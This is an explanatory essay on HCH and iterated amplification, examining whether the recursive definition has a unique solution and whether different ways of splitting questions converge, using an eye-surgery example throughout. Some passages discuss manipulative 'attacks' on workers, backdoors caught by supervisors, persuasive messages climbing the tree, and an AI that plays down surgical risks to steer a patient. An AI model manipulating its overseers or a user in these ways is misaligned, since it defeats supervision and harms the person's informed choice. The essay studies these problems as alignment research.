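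The cabinet's problem could easily come up in that last part of the surgery question. In one tree, three workers answer directly whether the taxi driver should have surgery, and two say no. In another, the same workers answer whether the risk is acceptable and whether she should have surgery if it is. One of the two who said no thinks the risk is unacceptable but would recommend surgery if it weren't. The other accepts the risk but thinks the savings are too small to justify an operation. Both questions get a yes by two to one, so the second tree leads to a recommendation for surgery.

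## Whether the recursive definition has a single solution

The judges in the contract case and the camps in the cabinet produced conflicting verdicts because they disagreed with each other. HCH partly avoids this problem because every worker in the tree is a copy of one person. But its definition is circular, and circular definitions don't always have exactly one solution. For example, the equation x = 2x − 3 has one solution, x = x has infinitely many, and x = x + 1 has none.

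If T is the table of answers the person can consult, F(T) is the table of answers she then gives. HCH is a fixed point of F, a table with F(T) = T. A developer can't start from such a table, so they start from another table T₀, such as the person's unaided answers, and apply F repeatedly. Applying it n times gives a tree n levels deep.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes that with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited time, amplification's training loop reaches "the fixed point", which is HCH. That wording implies that there is exactly one fixed point and that training reaches it, but both depend on how the person uses the machine.

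### Repeating, reversing and asking something simpler

Suppose she always passes her question to the machine unchanged and repeats its answer. Then F(T) = T for every table T, so every table is a solution. With 20 yes-or-no questions, there are 2^20, or about a million, solutions. A tree of any finite depth returns T₀, so if the model starts out producing noise, the tree returns the same noise.

Richard Kennaway raised this problem in a comment on paulfchristiano's post defining HCH. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh must do the same when given that question, so it isn't clear how the chain ever ends. Another reader, Vaniver, agreed that if each copy passes on the question unmodified, the chain is infinite and no copy ever does any work.

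A person can also end up reversing the machine's answer without meaning to. Take two questions about the taxi driver:

- Will haloes bother her much? Yes, if she still drives at night.
- Will she still drive at night? Yes, if haloes don't bother her much.

She drives at night unless haloes bother her, and haloes bother her exactly when she drives at night, so no table of definite answers is a solution. If T₀ says yes to both questions, the trees' answer to the question about haloes is yes at depths 0 and 1, no at depths 2 and 3, yes at depths 4 and 5, and it keeps switching every two depths. A developer who stopped at depth 9 would get yes, and one who stopped at depth 10 would get no.

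Random answers provide a solution, because if both tables give yes half the time, each is consistent with the other. But the trees don't approach this solution by themselves, and a random answer doesn't help a patient who wants to know about haloes. A better worker would notice that the question needn't have a yes-or-no answer, since the driver might keep some of her night shifts.

Training could converge even when the trees don't. If each round replaces only half of the model's old behaviour, the two probabilities of a yes go from 100% and 100% to 100% and 50%, then to 75% and 25%, and spiral in towards 50% each. Christiano and colleagues reported that their training was stable even though the target kept changing, but their toy problems had known answers, so this is little evidence about questions that have several solutions or no definite one.

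The third kind of person answers a question herself if she can, and otherwise asks only simpler ones. In Vaniver's example, Hugh can't prove a mathematical conjecture but could if he had three lemmas, so he asks for those. The copy asked to prove the first lemma needs three smaller results, and the copy asked to prove the first of those can do it directly.

The recursive definition has exactly one solution if every question can be given a size (0, 1, 2 and so on) such that the person answers questions of size 0 without help and uses only the answers to smaller questions for the rest. Every solution must then contain the same answers at size 0. Her answers at size 1 depend only on those, so every solution agrees there too, and the same reasoning applies to each larger size. A tree of depth n + 1 gives the right answers to all questions up to size n, whatever the starting table.

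Kennaway objected that a person who did this would only get the same answer he would have reached unaided, but faster. That is true only if the unaided person has far more time than anyone does. If each copy works for a day and asks ten questions, a tree with ten levels contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. paulfchristiano guessed that such a tree might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could also pass on pointers to material they hadn't read. The reader cousin_it doubted this, since a day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus.

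### When differences shrink

A person can have a single solution even if her questions go in circles. Suppose that every answer is a probability, and measure the distance between two tables by the largest difference between them on any question. If there is a number c below 1 such that

distance(F(T), F(T′)) ≤ c × distance(T, T′)

for every pair of tables, then F has exactly one fixed point. There can't be two, because applying F to two solutions leaves them as they are, whereas the condition says that it brings them closer together. The trees also approach the solution from any starting table, and each level reduces the remaining error to at most c times its previous size. (This is Banach's fixed-point theorem, a standard result. It is stricter than the stability condition in prover-estimator debate, which lets errors grow by a known factor.)

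For example, suppose a person thinks there is a 70% chance that the taxi driver will be glad to have had surgery. She asks the machine the same question and moves her estimate 60% of the way to its answer, so c = 0.6.

| Depth | Starting from 10% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 34% | 82% |
| 2 | 48% | 77% |
| 3 | 57% | 74% |
| 5 | 65% | 72% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% |

The starting point no longer affects the answer, but the machine hasn't helped, because 70% is what she thought to begin with. So a definition can have a single solution that is no better than a first guess.

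The condition fails easily. If the person instead answers 90% whenever the machine's answer is above 50%, and 10% otherwise, both 10% and 90% are solutions, and which one the trees reach depends on the starting table. Tables with values of 49% and 51% lead her to answers 80 points apart. The thresholds in Ought's film-review study can magnify small differences in the same way. This can allow more than one solution when the questions are circular, but not when each question leads only to simpler ones.

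An experimenter could test for this problem by giving two groups of people the same question with subanswers that differ by 20 points, and checking whether the groups' own answers differ by less. A smaller difference on average wouldn't be enough, because the theorem requires the differences to shrink on every question, and a single circle of questions where they don't could have two solutions.

### What Christiano granted

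Cousin_it had made the general point in another comment under the HCH post. He wrote that the process probably has many fixed points and that some might be strange. One was the universal answer that makes its reader repeat it, which Christiano had also worried about. Another was a version of HCH irrationally convinced of something, such as God's existence, without a proof it could communicate. Since developers would approximate HCH without simulating all those people, he asked whether the approximation would lead to the right fixed point.

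Christiano, who posts as paulfchristiano, agreed that if the queries aren't well-founded, HCH "isn't uniquely defined even once you specify H". Queries are well-founded if every chain of subquestions ends, as it does when the person asks only simpler ones. He added that if a bad solution exists, someone has to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method magically finding the right answer.

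This matters more here than it would for an ordinary computation, because choosing the best of several solutions requires a standard of what is best, and HCH was supposed to provide that standard. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes the same problem with an AI that only makes predictions. If it predicts that share prices will fall, people sell and prices do fall, but a prediction that they will rise could also come true. Ideally, the AI would choose the prediction that is better for humanity, but people turned to this kind of AI partly to avoid having to define what is better for humanity.

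Requiring well-founded questions could rule out questions that much of Christiano's case for HCH relied on, such as which considerations the person has overlooked or how to approach a problem. "How should I approach this question?" isn't clearly simpler than the question itself, and the copy who receives it may want to ask how to approach *that*.

Since the copies are identical, only the text a copy receives can make it stop. Vaniver suggested passing along a count of how many times the question has already been split, or the whole chain of questions so far, so that a copy can notice when the questions are going in a circle. Ought proposed giving the top question a budget of calls to workers. Each subquestion gets part of that budget, and its answer comes back with a note of how many calls it used. If every subquestion must have a smaller budget than the question above it, every chain ends,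 and the definition has one solution for each budget.

A counter that falls by one at each call doesn't resolve the circle about haloes and night shifts, because the answer is still yes for two values of the counter and no for the next two, as it was with depth. Showing each copy the whole chain helps her notice the circle, but she still has to break it with a guess, and where she breaks it depends on which question came first.

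### Programs that predict themselves

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) offers a more formal way to describe a machine that people consult about people who consult it. It studies an oracle that programs can query about each other, including programs that use the same oracle. A program can query whether program M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle returns yes if M's probability is above p and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

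To model HCH, let M be a simulation of the person, and let her ask the oracle only about simulations of herself facing other questions. She can find the probability of each possible reply by asking about different values of p. The oracle then replaces the table T, and F(T) = T means that its answers must be correct about people who have heard them.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle meeting this requirement exists. The theorem holds even for a program that queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then outputs the opposite, because the oracle can answer by flipping a fair coin. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, add that every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin flip. So this program, the formal counterpart of the person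 who reverses the machine's answer, has a single solution once answers can be random.

The existence theorem doesn't guarantee a single solution in general. Suppose the program asks the same question and does what the oracle predicts. The oracle can then be right by always saying 1, always saying 0, or flipping a fair coin. Fallenstein and colleagues also proved a more general result about games. If programs use the oracle to choose their best moves, they play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own move. For every equilibrium of the game, some oracle makes the players follow it.

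Many games have several equilibria, and one such game could easily come up in a tree. Suppose that copies of the same careful person, working on the surgery question, have to report "serious" side effects, and that the word could mean effects lasting over a month or over a year. Each copy mainly wants to use the word as the others do, so she asks the machine what it means here and accepts the answer. Repeating the machine is sensible in this case, but it makes "a month" and "a year" both solutions. If the patient has haloes for three months and the person at the top rules out surgery for any serious side effect, the first meaning leads to glasses and the second may lead to surgery.

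Wyeth and colleagues describe a reflective oracle as selecting one fixed point that all the players know. They also show that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce guesses that get closer and closer to the oracle's answers, although it may never be able to determine how close they are. The players' reasoning fits both "a month" and "a year", so the choice between them depends on how someone builds the oracle. The oracle can fill in any probabilities for a program that never finishes and never consults it.

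A full reflective oracle is too powerful to be a realistic model of HCH. It can report what a program would output however long the program takes, whereas a person in HCH has perhaps an hour. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* therefore limits programs' running time. Limiting each program separately isn't enough, because a program can do some of the work and then query the oracle about a version of itself with a much higher time limit. HCH has a similar loophole if each copy has an hour but the number of copies is unlimited. The post closes the loophole by applying the original limit to the whole chain of calls.

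Only finitely many queries fit under the limit, and the post concludes that a consistent set of answers exists. A commenter said the existence proof didn't seem rigorous, but he expected it to go through. This is some evidence that a realistic HCH has at least one solution if answers can be random. There may be more than one, since programs under a shared limit can still call each other in circles. Requiring each call to have a smaller budget than the one before prevents this circularity.

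### One solution for each person

Even if a developer rules out circular questions and each person has exactly one solution, HCH is a different table for each person. In the example with the 60% weight, someone who thought surgery had a 70% chance of pleasing the taxi driver had 70% as her only solution. Someone whose own estimate was 40% and who used the machine in the same way would have 40%. The condition on shrinking differences makes the starting table irrelevant, but F still depends on the person's own views.

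In the discussion under paulfchristiano's post, Rafael Harth wrote that HCH is really a family of schemes, with one member for each choice of a person *h* and a thinking time *t*. He thought it unclear whether any person with an hour per question would make the tree superhumanly good at answering questions, and said this depends on some version of the factored cognition hypothesis. The allowed length of messages is another parameter. A worker limited to 400 characters may report the chance of haloes and leave out the patient's job, while one allowed 4,000 might include both.

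Even "fifteen minutes per worker" doesn't settle the matter. Ought listed three things that could happen while a worker waits for her subanswers:

- Her timer stops, which gives her more time to think than the limit intended.
- Another worker takes over using her notes, so that anything she didn't write down is lost.
- She writes a simple program in advance that combines the subanswers when they arrive.

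The third option would make her choose the combination rule before seeing what it will combine. If she decides to count factors, nobody reconsiders that choice after reading the comparison on risk. Ought preferred the second option.

The definition holds the person fixed, so her copies don't get better at splitting questions over time, as she would with practice. Practice would change her function F, and so may change her table.

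In the same post, Christiano defines two more versions that replace the copies with software. In one, a prediction algorithm guesses what the person would say after consulting the algorithm's own guesses. In the other, a betting market produces the guesses. Each is a separate circular definition with its own fixed points. He warns that the first is "totally different" from asking the algorithm to predict HCH itself, which would generally give better predictions but is harder to implement.

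### Who writes the manual

Hubinger thinks HCH's safety depends heavily on which people are in the tree and what policy they follow. He treats this partly as a strength, because developers can control what those people do. That raises the question of how much of the policy should come from the worker rather than the developers. Discussions of HCH have described the worker in three ways.

In the *Mechanical Turk* picture, named after Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, a developer hires someone to read questions, think briefly, ask subquestions and return answers. The hope is that a well-meaning person who reasons in ordinary language will keep the tree's reasoning close to normal human thought, and that others can read the messages. But good intentions may not be enough, because a worker could unknowingly hand part of the problem to an unsafe procedure, and this picture includes no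 plan for that.

In the *lookup table* picture, a team of safety researchers writes out, say, 100 million questions, with the subquestions to ask for each and a short program to combine the answers. The team can test the table and try to prove properties of it. The "human" in HCH is then a call to this table.

The *overseer's manual* is a compromise in which the team writes instructions for splitting questions and a trained worker follows them. She can handle questions the team never listed, much as a translator can put any ten-word English sentence into German without a list of all such sentences. The manual can also define terms, so the copies would not have to agree by themselves on what "serious" means.

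A rule that requires every subquestion to be simpler or to carry a smaller budget can guarantee a single solution if workers follow it. The participants in Ought's reading-test sessions, however, didn't consistently follow their proposed norms.

A strong objection to relying on the lookup table or the manual is that it gives up part of amplification's appeal. The system was supposed to learn to reason in ways people endorse, so researchers wouldn't have to find and solve every important problem of reasoning in advance. If the worker only carries out the team's instructions, the people who wrote them have to solve those problems themselves. A mistake in their advice about weighing evidence would be repeated throughout the tree.

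The reply is that writing the manual is a smaller job than writing a complete formal theory of reasoning. A worker can notice a typo in a question and answer what the asker meant, which a table can't do unless someone listed the misspelt version. The team can also add many extra questions to the tree to check an answer. But the manual's authors still need some way to catch each kind of mistake, and short messages make it harder for the worker to notice that something is wrong.

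For the taxi driver, the burden includes deciding how to split questions of value. One team's manual might have workers split them by factors, and another's by outcomes. If both manuals forbade circular questions, each would have exactly one solution, but the two solutions could still differ on whether she should have surgery. Each team might use its own tree to work out how to improve its manual, but the workers would still split that question according to the old manual.

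## Whether good procedures would agree, and what follows if they do not

The two teams with different manuals might still come to agree if their trees were big enough. Workers in a factor tree can ask what an outcome tree would look at, learn about the taxi driver's night shifts, and give haloes more weight. Workers in an outcome tree can ask what a list of factors would have included, and pick up the ten years of savings. If the workers in each tree can find whatever those in the other find and correct for it, the manuals affect how long the work takes but not the judgment they reach.

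### Universality

Christiano tried to make part of this idea exact in *Towards formalizing universality*. Roughly, a question-answering system is *universal* if it is better informed than any simpler computation, however that computation reasons. He wanted this property for safety. For example, if an AI proposed a computer design with a working backdoor, a universal team of supervisors would know about the backdoor.

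"Better informed" is hard to define. It can't mean having more accurate beliefs about everything, because even learning a true fact makes some beliefs worse. Someone who learns that a surgeon has an excellent record becomes more confident about all her operations, including the one that goes wrong. Christiano therefore uses the viewpoint of an observer. Let E be the observer's expectations, and let E₁ and E₂ be those of two systems. The first system *dominates* the second if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two systems' beliefs,

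E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ]

The observer uses the first system's estimate, whatever else she learns about the two systems. If the first system's estimate of the risk of haloes is 10% and the second's is 30%, she expects 10%.

Suppose that, from one observer's viewpoint, a factor tree and an outcome tree each dominate the other. Let Φ be the event that the factor tree gives the higher estimate of X. Given Φ, the observer's expectation of X must equal both the average of the factor tree's estimates and the average of the outcome tree's. These averages can't be equal, because the factor tree's estimate is always higher given Φ. She must therefore assign Φ zero probability. The same argument applies to the event that the factor tree's estimate is lower, so she is certain that the two trees give the same estimate.

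Two trees of the same size needn't dominate each other, because a universal system only has to dominate simpler ones. In the discussion under his post, Christiano said he was aiming for things like a version of HCH with a budget of kn dominating one with a budget of n, for some constant k above 1. If k = 2, we can build a series that alternates between a factor tree with 1,000 workers, an outcome tree with 2,000, a factor tree with 4,000 and so on, with each tree dominating all the earlier ones together. Whatever the answers so far, the observer then expects the next estimate to equal the latest one on average. If X is the probability of some event, then by a standard result about such series, the expected squared changes add up to at most 0.25, however long the series is. So the two kinds of tree settle on the same number.

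This is a real argument for agreement, but reaching it may take many doublings of the number of workers. At most 25 doublings can have an expected squared change of 0.01 or more, which is a typical change of about ten percentage points. Twenty-five doublings multiply the number of workers by about 33 million, and the large changes needn't all come in the first 25.

The argument is also limited because nobody has shown that trees of people are universal. Christiano doubted that any of his candidates would be universal if people had to handle arbitrarily complex inputs, which he thought would probably make those people behave badly.

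The result also depends on the observer. A debate judged by Paul may be universal from Paul's viewpoint, but he can't regard one judged by Alice as universal unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. In Christiano's example, Google's engineers could conclude at most that *they* believe their AI serves its users reasonably well. A user with other beliefs might disagree. Christiano compared this with any other product, and added that the engineers could choose to defer to the user's beliefs, though "eventually these evaluations do need to bottom out somewhere". He hoped that a better definition, based on justified belief, would remove the dependence on an observer, but he didn't see how to write one.

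The third limit matters most for the taxi driver. X has to be a quantity the observer can have expectations about, such as how many patients get haloes. How much haloes should count against savings isn't obviously such a quantity. We could let X be the weight the driver would settle on after long reflection. But then two procedures can converge on X only if all good ways of reflecting lead her to the same weight, and whether they do is the question we started with.

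### What workers lose when a question is simple enough to be safe

Each tree can correct for what the other would notice only if its workers have enough context. But some of amplification's protection against manipulation comes from giving workers less context.

In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano considers "attacks", messages that make a worker stop cooperating. An attack might be a clever argument for sabotaging the project. If ten copies of a person read the same argument, all ten fail, so a vote among them doesn't help. Christiano hopes to split each question into simpler ones until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack.

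Christiano measures a question's simplicity by how often it would turn up in a random process that, half of the time, picks a question and then one of its subquestions. "When did it happen?" is simple because it could come from questions about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. On his first estimate, if every question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion is sure to be simpler than its parent only if nobody who sees it could guess the parent with more than a 1 in 32 chance of being right. The subquestion therefore has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent. Christiano thought the real requirement was milder and that someone would find a better definition.

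"How likely are lasting haloes?" would score well on this measure, because thousands of patients' questions could lead to it. But it leaves out the taxi, and a worker can't point out that night driving matters here if nothing she sees mentions driving. So workers in a tree that is hard to manipulate may also be slow to discover something that workers in another tree would have noticed.

Christiano accepts that splitting a task can lose ability. A bilingual person can translate a sentence but can't explain how she does it, so she has no good way to split the task. He proposes to split it anyway, with no translator seeing the whole sentence, even if workers end up with advice such as consulting a dictionary. He calls workers who see this little an "impoverished overseer", and the key question for him is whether enough of them together could still become arbitrarily smart. If they could, the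 simple questions they answer would form a core for all reasoning. He gave about even odds that, if amplification works well, it will use a core that researchers understand instead of a messy one learned from people. Teams that shared such a core would have one less reason to disagree. He expected the core to automate the way people tackle questions like "what is the right decision theory?", but not to contain the answers.

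### Wentworth's doubts

Defenders of HCH often compare it to a person thinking for a very long time. One of them used the example of buying a house. With years to spare, she could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities. She could instead divide the work among many copies of herself, with one checking a neighbourhood's safety, another checking its prices, and a third combining their reports. Further copies would then compare neighbourhoods until one was left.

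John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this assumes the problem can be split. The example can also be split in more than one way. One copy could rate safety in every neighbourhood, which would put all the safety ratings on the same scale. If a different copy rates safety in each neighbourhood, a nervous copy and a relaxed one may give very different ratings to equally safe streets.

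In a 2022 Alignment Forum post, Wentworth argued that people are bad at dividing up mental work, as organisations show every day. He called the post an uncharitable rant that didn't represent his considered view. A business owner who knows contract law, he argued, usually gets a better contract than one who has to explain her aims to a lawyer, even though a good general solution to this problem would be worth a lot of money. Production lines and competitive markets show that some problems do split well, but he thinks people rarely find good new splits. A reader with experience of engineering teams agreed. On his projects, the best fix for a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, so everyone had to understand much of everyone else's work.

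Some of Wentworth's points apply to how questions are worded and split. Someone who doesn't know a field can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake, or identify anyone else who can, so she can't solve the problem by delegating it. Once a person puts her question into English, the words are already a stand-in for what she wants to know. Even if a boss explains a whole problem to her staff without splitting it, they may solve the wrong one. Similarly, "should I have surgery?" might stand for "how do I stop breaking my glasses at work?", in which case both trees would answer the wrong question.

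He also worried that, with enough workers, the messages that reach the top may be those that are best at getting people to pass them on. For example, a worker deep in the tree might ignore her question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If her argument is gripping, each worker above her passes it up.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that a tree of AI workers differs from a company in several ways. The workers are copies of one model that is trying to do the task. Developers can design an elaborate way of working together once and use it everywhere, whereas a company has to teach it to every new employee. After 100 rounds in which each worker can ask two subquestions, amplification approximates an organisation of 2^100 workers, which could use strategies that no company can. Shah had also predicted, before anyone played Ought's Relay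 game, that ten minutes would be far too short for the harder problems. Wentworth accepted the point about designing the method once, but said that if the proposal depends on it, testing it on people should be a high priority. He saw no reason to expect sheer size to help, since organisations seem to get worse as they grow.

Wei Dai, who was himself sceptical of HCH, thought that Wentworth relied too much on comparisons with human institutions. In economic theory, waste inside organisations comes largely from people having different interests, so he asked why shared aims and unlimited free labour wouldn't be enough to fix it. Wentworth pointed to startups of about 20 people, where coordination was still a problem even though hardly anyone was trying to grab credit. Another participant thought Wentworth's argument showed that HCH would be inefficient, not that it would give wrong answers.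 The person at the top could pass the question unaltered to many teams, who would spend over 99% of their time checking each other's work and might end up reporting that they didn't know.

If good splits are rare, as Wentworth argues, most of the trees people have built so far used bad ones, and their disagreements are weak evidence about whether good procedures would disagree. There might even be so few good ways to split a question that developers would have little choice. But they would still have to recognise a good split, and on questions of value they have no results to judge it by.

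### Asking which procedure to use

A developer could use the tree itself to work on that problem, by asking it how best to split questions. Christiano's work on universality gives some support for this. Suppose that a process f that we have reason to trust designs a new process g. We trust g because f judged it trustworthy. A universal reasoner would also understand the reasons for that judgment, and could evaluate g using all the information f has. If each process designs the next for several generations, and the factor tree and the outcome tree lead to the same successor, it won't matter much which tree the developer started with.

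However, someone also has to word and split the question of which procedure to use. A factor tree might compare the two procedures on coverage, cost and ease of checking, with factor trees doing better on two of the three. An outcome tree might compare what happens to patients who follow each tree's recommendation, with outcome trees leaving fewer of them with side effects they regret. Each procedure would then favor itself, which is another way for a circular definition to have more than one solution.

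If the disagreement is about facts, someone can settle it by comparing each tree's forecasts with what happened to real patients. That doesn't work when the trees differ in which results they count. For example, a patient who saved thousands and now avoids driving at night is a success if judged by savings but a failure if judged by night driving.

Wentworth also asked where the process would end if a person asks her copies which questions to ask, and they ask their own copies the same thing. Watching the tree doesn't help, because an observer can't see that it has missed something unless she already knows what it should have found. The reply was that the system includes people because nobody can write out the full list of questions in advance, and that a carefully chosen team with a few weeks and access to HCH would probably find what it needed.

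Wentworth conceded that the same argument applies to our own thinking, and that we can't do any better there. That seems right, so the regress is not a defect specific to amplification. Everyone who reflects on how to reflect starts with habits she didn't choose. The important question is how much the starting point affects the result, which experimenters could measure. They could start with twenty different manuals, have the workers in each tree revise their manual several times, and check whether the manuals become more alike. Some might never converge. For example, a worker who wants to protect her moral views from change will prefer a procedure that leaves them alone, as will all her copies.

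### Running several splits

Nobody knows in advance which split is best, so a developer might run several and look into any disagreement. This works well when the disagreement comes from lost context. When one split of the surgery question gave 84% and another gave 72%, someone who compared the two trees piece by piece could have traced the gap to the worker who hadn't heard about the reading glasses, and corrected it.

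Errors the trees share are harder to catch. Suppose each of two trees gets 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and someone finds the right answer whenever the trees disagree.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that both trees get wrong | 1 | 8 |
| Questions on which the trees disagree | 18 | 4 |
| Wrong answers left after the investigation | 1 | 8 |

The trees in the second column agree on 96% of the questions, compared with 82% in the first, but they leave eight times as many errors. A developer who judged a set of procedures by how well they agree would pick the wrong column. Averaging the trees' answers doesn't remove errors they share. If workers in every tree overestimate the risk of haloes because haloes are easy to picture, the average is also too high, and the close agreement makes it look reliable.

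An average also depends on which splits go into it. If it includes three slightly different factor trees and one outcome tree, the factor trees get three-quarters of the weight. The consumer adviser's rubric gave savings extra weight in the same way, by making money and time separate criteria. The developer could give each kind of split equal weight instead, but would then have to decide what the kinds are.

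Splits are most useful as a check if they differ in whatever might cause a shared error. One tree could include a question about the chance of haloes, and another a question about the chance of clear night vision. The trees could also use evidence from different clinics and be answered by workers with different training. Including questions with known answers would show how often all the trees are wrong on the same question, though only for questions of fact.

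The patient is the obvious person to decide how much weight haloes should get. She can look at both trees, learn why they differ, and make up her mind. An experimenter could test whether this resolves the disagreement by showing half of a group of patients the factor tree first and the other half the outcome tree first. If both halves reach the same decisions, patients can probably resolve the disagreement by thinking about it. If they don't, the patients' final judgments also depend on how the question is presented, as the trees' results do.

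### Advisers who know everything

Philosophers have debated a similar problem. On some views, what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. David Sobel in 1994, and Connie Rosati and Don Loeb in 1995, questioned whether there is any one thing she would want. She has to learn the facts in some order and form, and these can affect how she responds. A patient who vividly imagines years of haloes before hearing about the savings may find the savings trivial, while the same patient, given the same facts, may find the haloes minor if she gets used to the idea of the savings first.

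In Sobel's version, the adviser would have to know what two lives are like from the inside to compare them properly, but living one changes how she experiences the other. Someone who has spent ten years without glasses can't then find out how life with glasses feels to a person who has never gone without them. One fix is for her to forget each life before she starts the next, and to remember them all at the end. Rosati added that by the time the adviser has learned all this, she may be so unlike the original person that it is unclear why her wishes should count.

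HCH closely resembles the repair that uses forgetting. One copy can read about haloes first and another about savings first, and neither affects the other. But the person at the top still has to read both reports in some order. In other respects HCH is further from the ideal than the philosophers' adviser, because nobody in the tree knows everything and most workers know the patient only from a few lines of text.

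Carlsmith, whose six premises about AI risk the superforecasters judged, examined "idealizing subjectivism" in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). This is the view that an idealised version of a person sets the standard for her values. He raises three kinds of worry about it. The first is circularity, because a person may need her idealised self to say which way of idealising her is correct. The second is indeterminacy, because different ways of idealising her may give different results. Both worries also arise for amplification. The third is passivity, because the view treats her values as something to find out, when part of the job may be to decide what they are.

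He concludes that the view can't provide the privileged, authoritative standard that some people want from it, especially without strong empirical assumptions, such as that different ways of reflecting converge. Two modest points still hold. People can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can choose how much authority to give the results of various processes. Applied to amplification, the first point means that a tree's verdict could correct a patient's mistaken belief that haloes always fade within a week. The second means that she could choose to treat the verdict as authoritative, but it wouldn't be her "real" view before she did.

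Defenders of a single standard can fairly reply that a fully informed adviser would also know about order effects. If she learns that she would have chosen glasses had she heard the facts in the opposite order, she can stop treating her leaning towards surgery as a firm preference and call it a close case. Indeterminacy in some cases also doesn't imply indeterminacy in all, because many judgments would be the same whatever order she learned the facts in. For example, she is very unlikely to want an infection that a clean instrument would have prevented.

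A third reply is to idealise in small steps. In the discussion of his essay, Carlsmith agreed that it is reasonable to defer to a slightly improved version of ourselves, including on how to go on improving. The person can then understand and endorse each step, which makes the result easier to accept. But small steps can still lead to different results. For example, two teams could each revise a manual by following the old manual's guidance on revisions and end up with different manuals.

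### Three outcomes for one request

Different procedures don't have to choose the same reply in order to be compatible. Suppose that each procedure picks a best reply to a request and also marks every reply it would accept. Three things can then happen:

- **The procedures pick the same reply.** If the taxi driver asks whether a surgeon can simply undo the operation should she dislike the result, both trees will tell her no.
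- **They pick different replies, but each accepts the other's choice.** Asked what she should raise at her consultation, the factor tree puts cost first and the outcome tree puts night vision first. Either list would do.
- **They reject each other's choices.** She asks for a one-word recommendation. The factor tree picks surgery and treats "glasses" as bad advice, and the outcome tree does the reverse.

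Only the last of these gives an AI conflicting targets, and even then a compromise may exist. If the driver allows two sentences, this reply might be acceptable under both trees: "Surgery would probably save you money, but a lasting halo could make night driving hard. Ask to have your risk measured before you decide." Compromise is impossible only if no permitted reply is acceptable under both.

Whether two procedures conflict depends largely on how strict each one is. Suppose the factor tree scores surgery at 62 and glasses at 58, while the outcome tree scores them at 57 and 63. If a recommendation is acceptable when it scores within 10 points of the best one, both options are acceptable under both trees, so the trees are compatible. If the margin is 3 points, each tree's top choice is unacceptable under the other. The developer who sets the margin therefore partly determines how many conflicts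 there are.

Training can also turn a harmless difference into a real one. If an AI gets more reward for whichever reply scores highest, even by a point, it will learn to recommend surgery every time when trained on one tree's scores and glasses every time when trained on the other's, although both replies were acceptable under both trees. Giving every acceptable reply the same reward would avoid this, but the AI would no longer learn to prefer a very good reply to an adequate one.

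A developer could estimate how common each outcome is by having two trees answer the same few thousand requests and then judge each other's replies with the source hidden. None of the experiments on people or models did this. They counted correct answers or compared scores, which doesn't show whether one procedure would have accepted the other's reply.

### Four positions on conflict

People who accept that procedures sometimes conflict can still disagree about what the conflict means. Suppose the taxi driver insists on a one-word recommendation and the trees reject each other's choices.

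| Position | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| There is one target, and each tree approximates it | Deliberates further, then gives its best guess about where both trees would end up |
| There is a family of targets, and someone has to choose | Follows the procedure that was chosen, and is open about which one it is |
| There is a target only where procedures agree | Gives her the facts that both trees accept, and doesn't recommend either option |
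| Amplification doesn't need a unique target | Gives any honest, safe reply, and leaves the decision in her hands |

The first position fits Christiano's original description of HCH as a way to specify a person's enlightened judgment. It is most convincing for facts, where the argument from universality applies and mistakes eventually come to light. Its defenders can also say that two small trees may conflict only because both are crude. On the weight of haloes, though, further deliberation may only make the people in each tree more confident of their answer. And an AI that has to reply today needs some procedure for guessing what the trees would eventually conclude, so someone must still choose a procedure.

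On the second position, the developer admits to making a choice and defends it. Better grounds might be that the procedure predicts well on questions with known answers, that the people it advises can follow its reasoning, or that they had a say in choosing it. It isn't enough that the procedure favours itself when used to choose between procedures, since the same can be true of a rival. For a personal matter like eye surgery, the AI could let each patient pick a procedure. Two drivers with the same eyesight might then get different advice, which seems fine if they have different priorities. Individual choice is harder when a city is choosing between two transit designs, because residents would pick different procedures but share one result. Whoever makes the early choices about how a group should deliberate can shift power within the group before the deliberation has really started.

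The third position avoids choosing between procedures, but it may leave the AI with few recommendations to make. If ten procedures each depart from the usual answer on 5% of requests, independently of each other, all ten give the usual answer on only about 60% of requests (0.95^10). Each new procedure lowers that share, so someone has to decide which procedures are good enough to block a recommendation. Declining to recommend anything isn't neutral either. A driver who gets no recommendation will probably keep her glasses, the same result as following the outcome tree.

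People who take the fourth position give up the claim that HCH defines the best reply but keep amplification as a way to supervise AI. Shah wrote that safety requires something like a large team of non-experts being as capable as an expert, and that he compared the team to a person thinking for a long time mostly to give an intuition for why this might be possible. Christiano's standard in *Towards formalizing universality* is similar in spirit. Nobody can guarantee that an AI will never trick its supervisors, so he asks for a situation in which we no longer expect it to. On this view, surgery and glasses can both be good enough recommendations if the AI is honest about the risks and does what the driver asks.

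Another advantage of this position is that developers can test some of what it requires. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano calculates that ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds during working hours would produce about two million a year, and he thinks it is feasible to search 100 million random questions for attacks on a worker. He feels fairly safe assuming that that many questions contain no attack, but not that 10^30 questions would contain none.

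But good enough supervision still depends on how people split the task. Christiano gives the example of one worker answering "what does the user want?" and another answering "what behaviour is best according to those values?" Each question seems harmless, but together they produce an AI that pursues its own estimate of the user's values instead of following her instructions, as intended. If it concluded that the taxi driver cares most about money, it might play down the haloes so that she books the operation. He thought the person splitting the task would have to understand which kinds of optimisation cause this, and that good sense alone wouldn't be enough.

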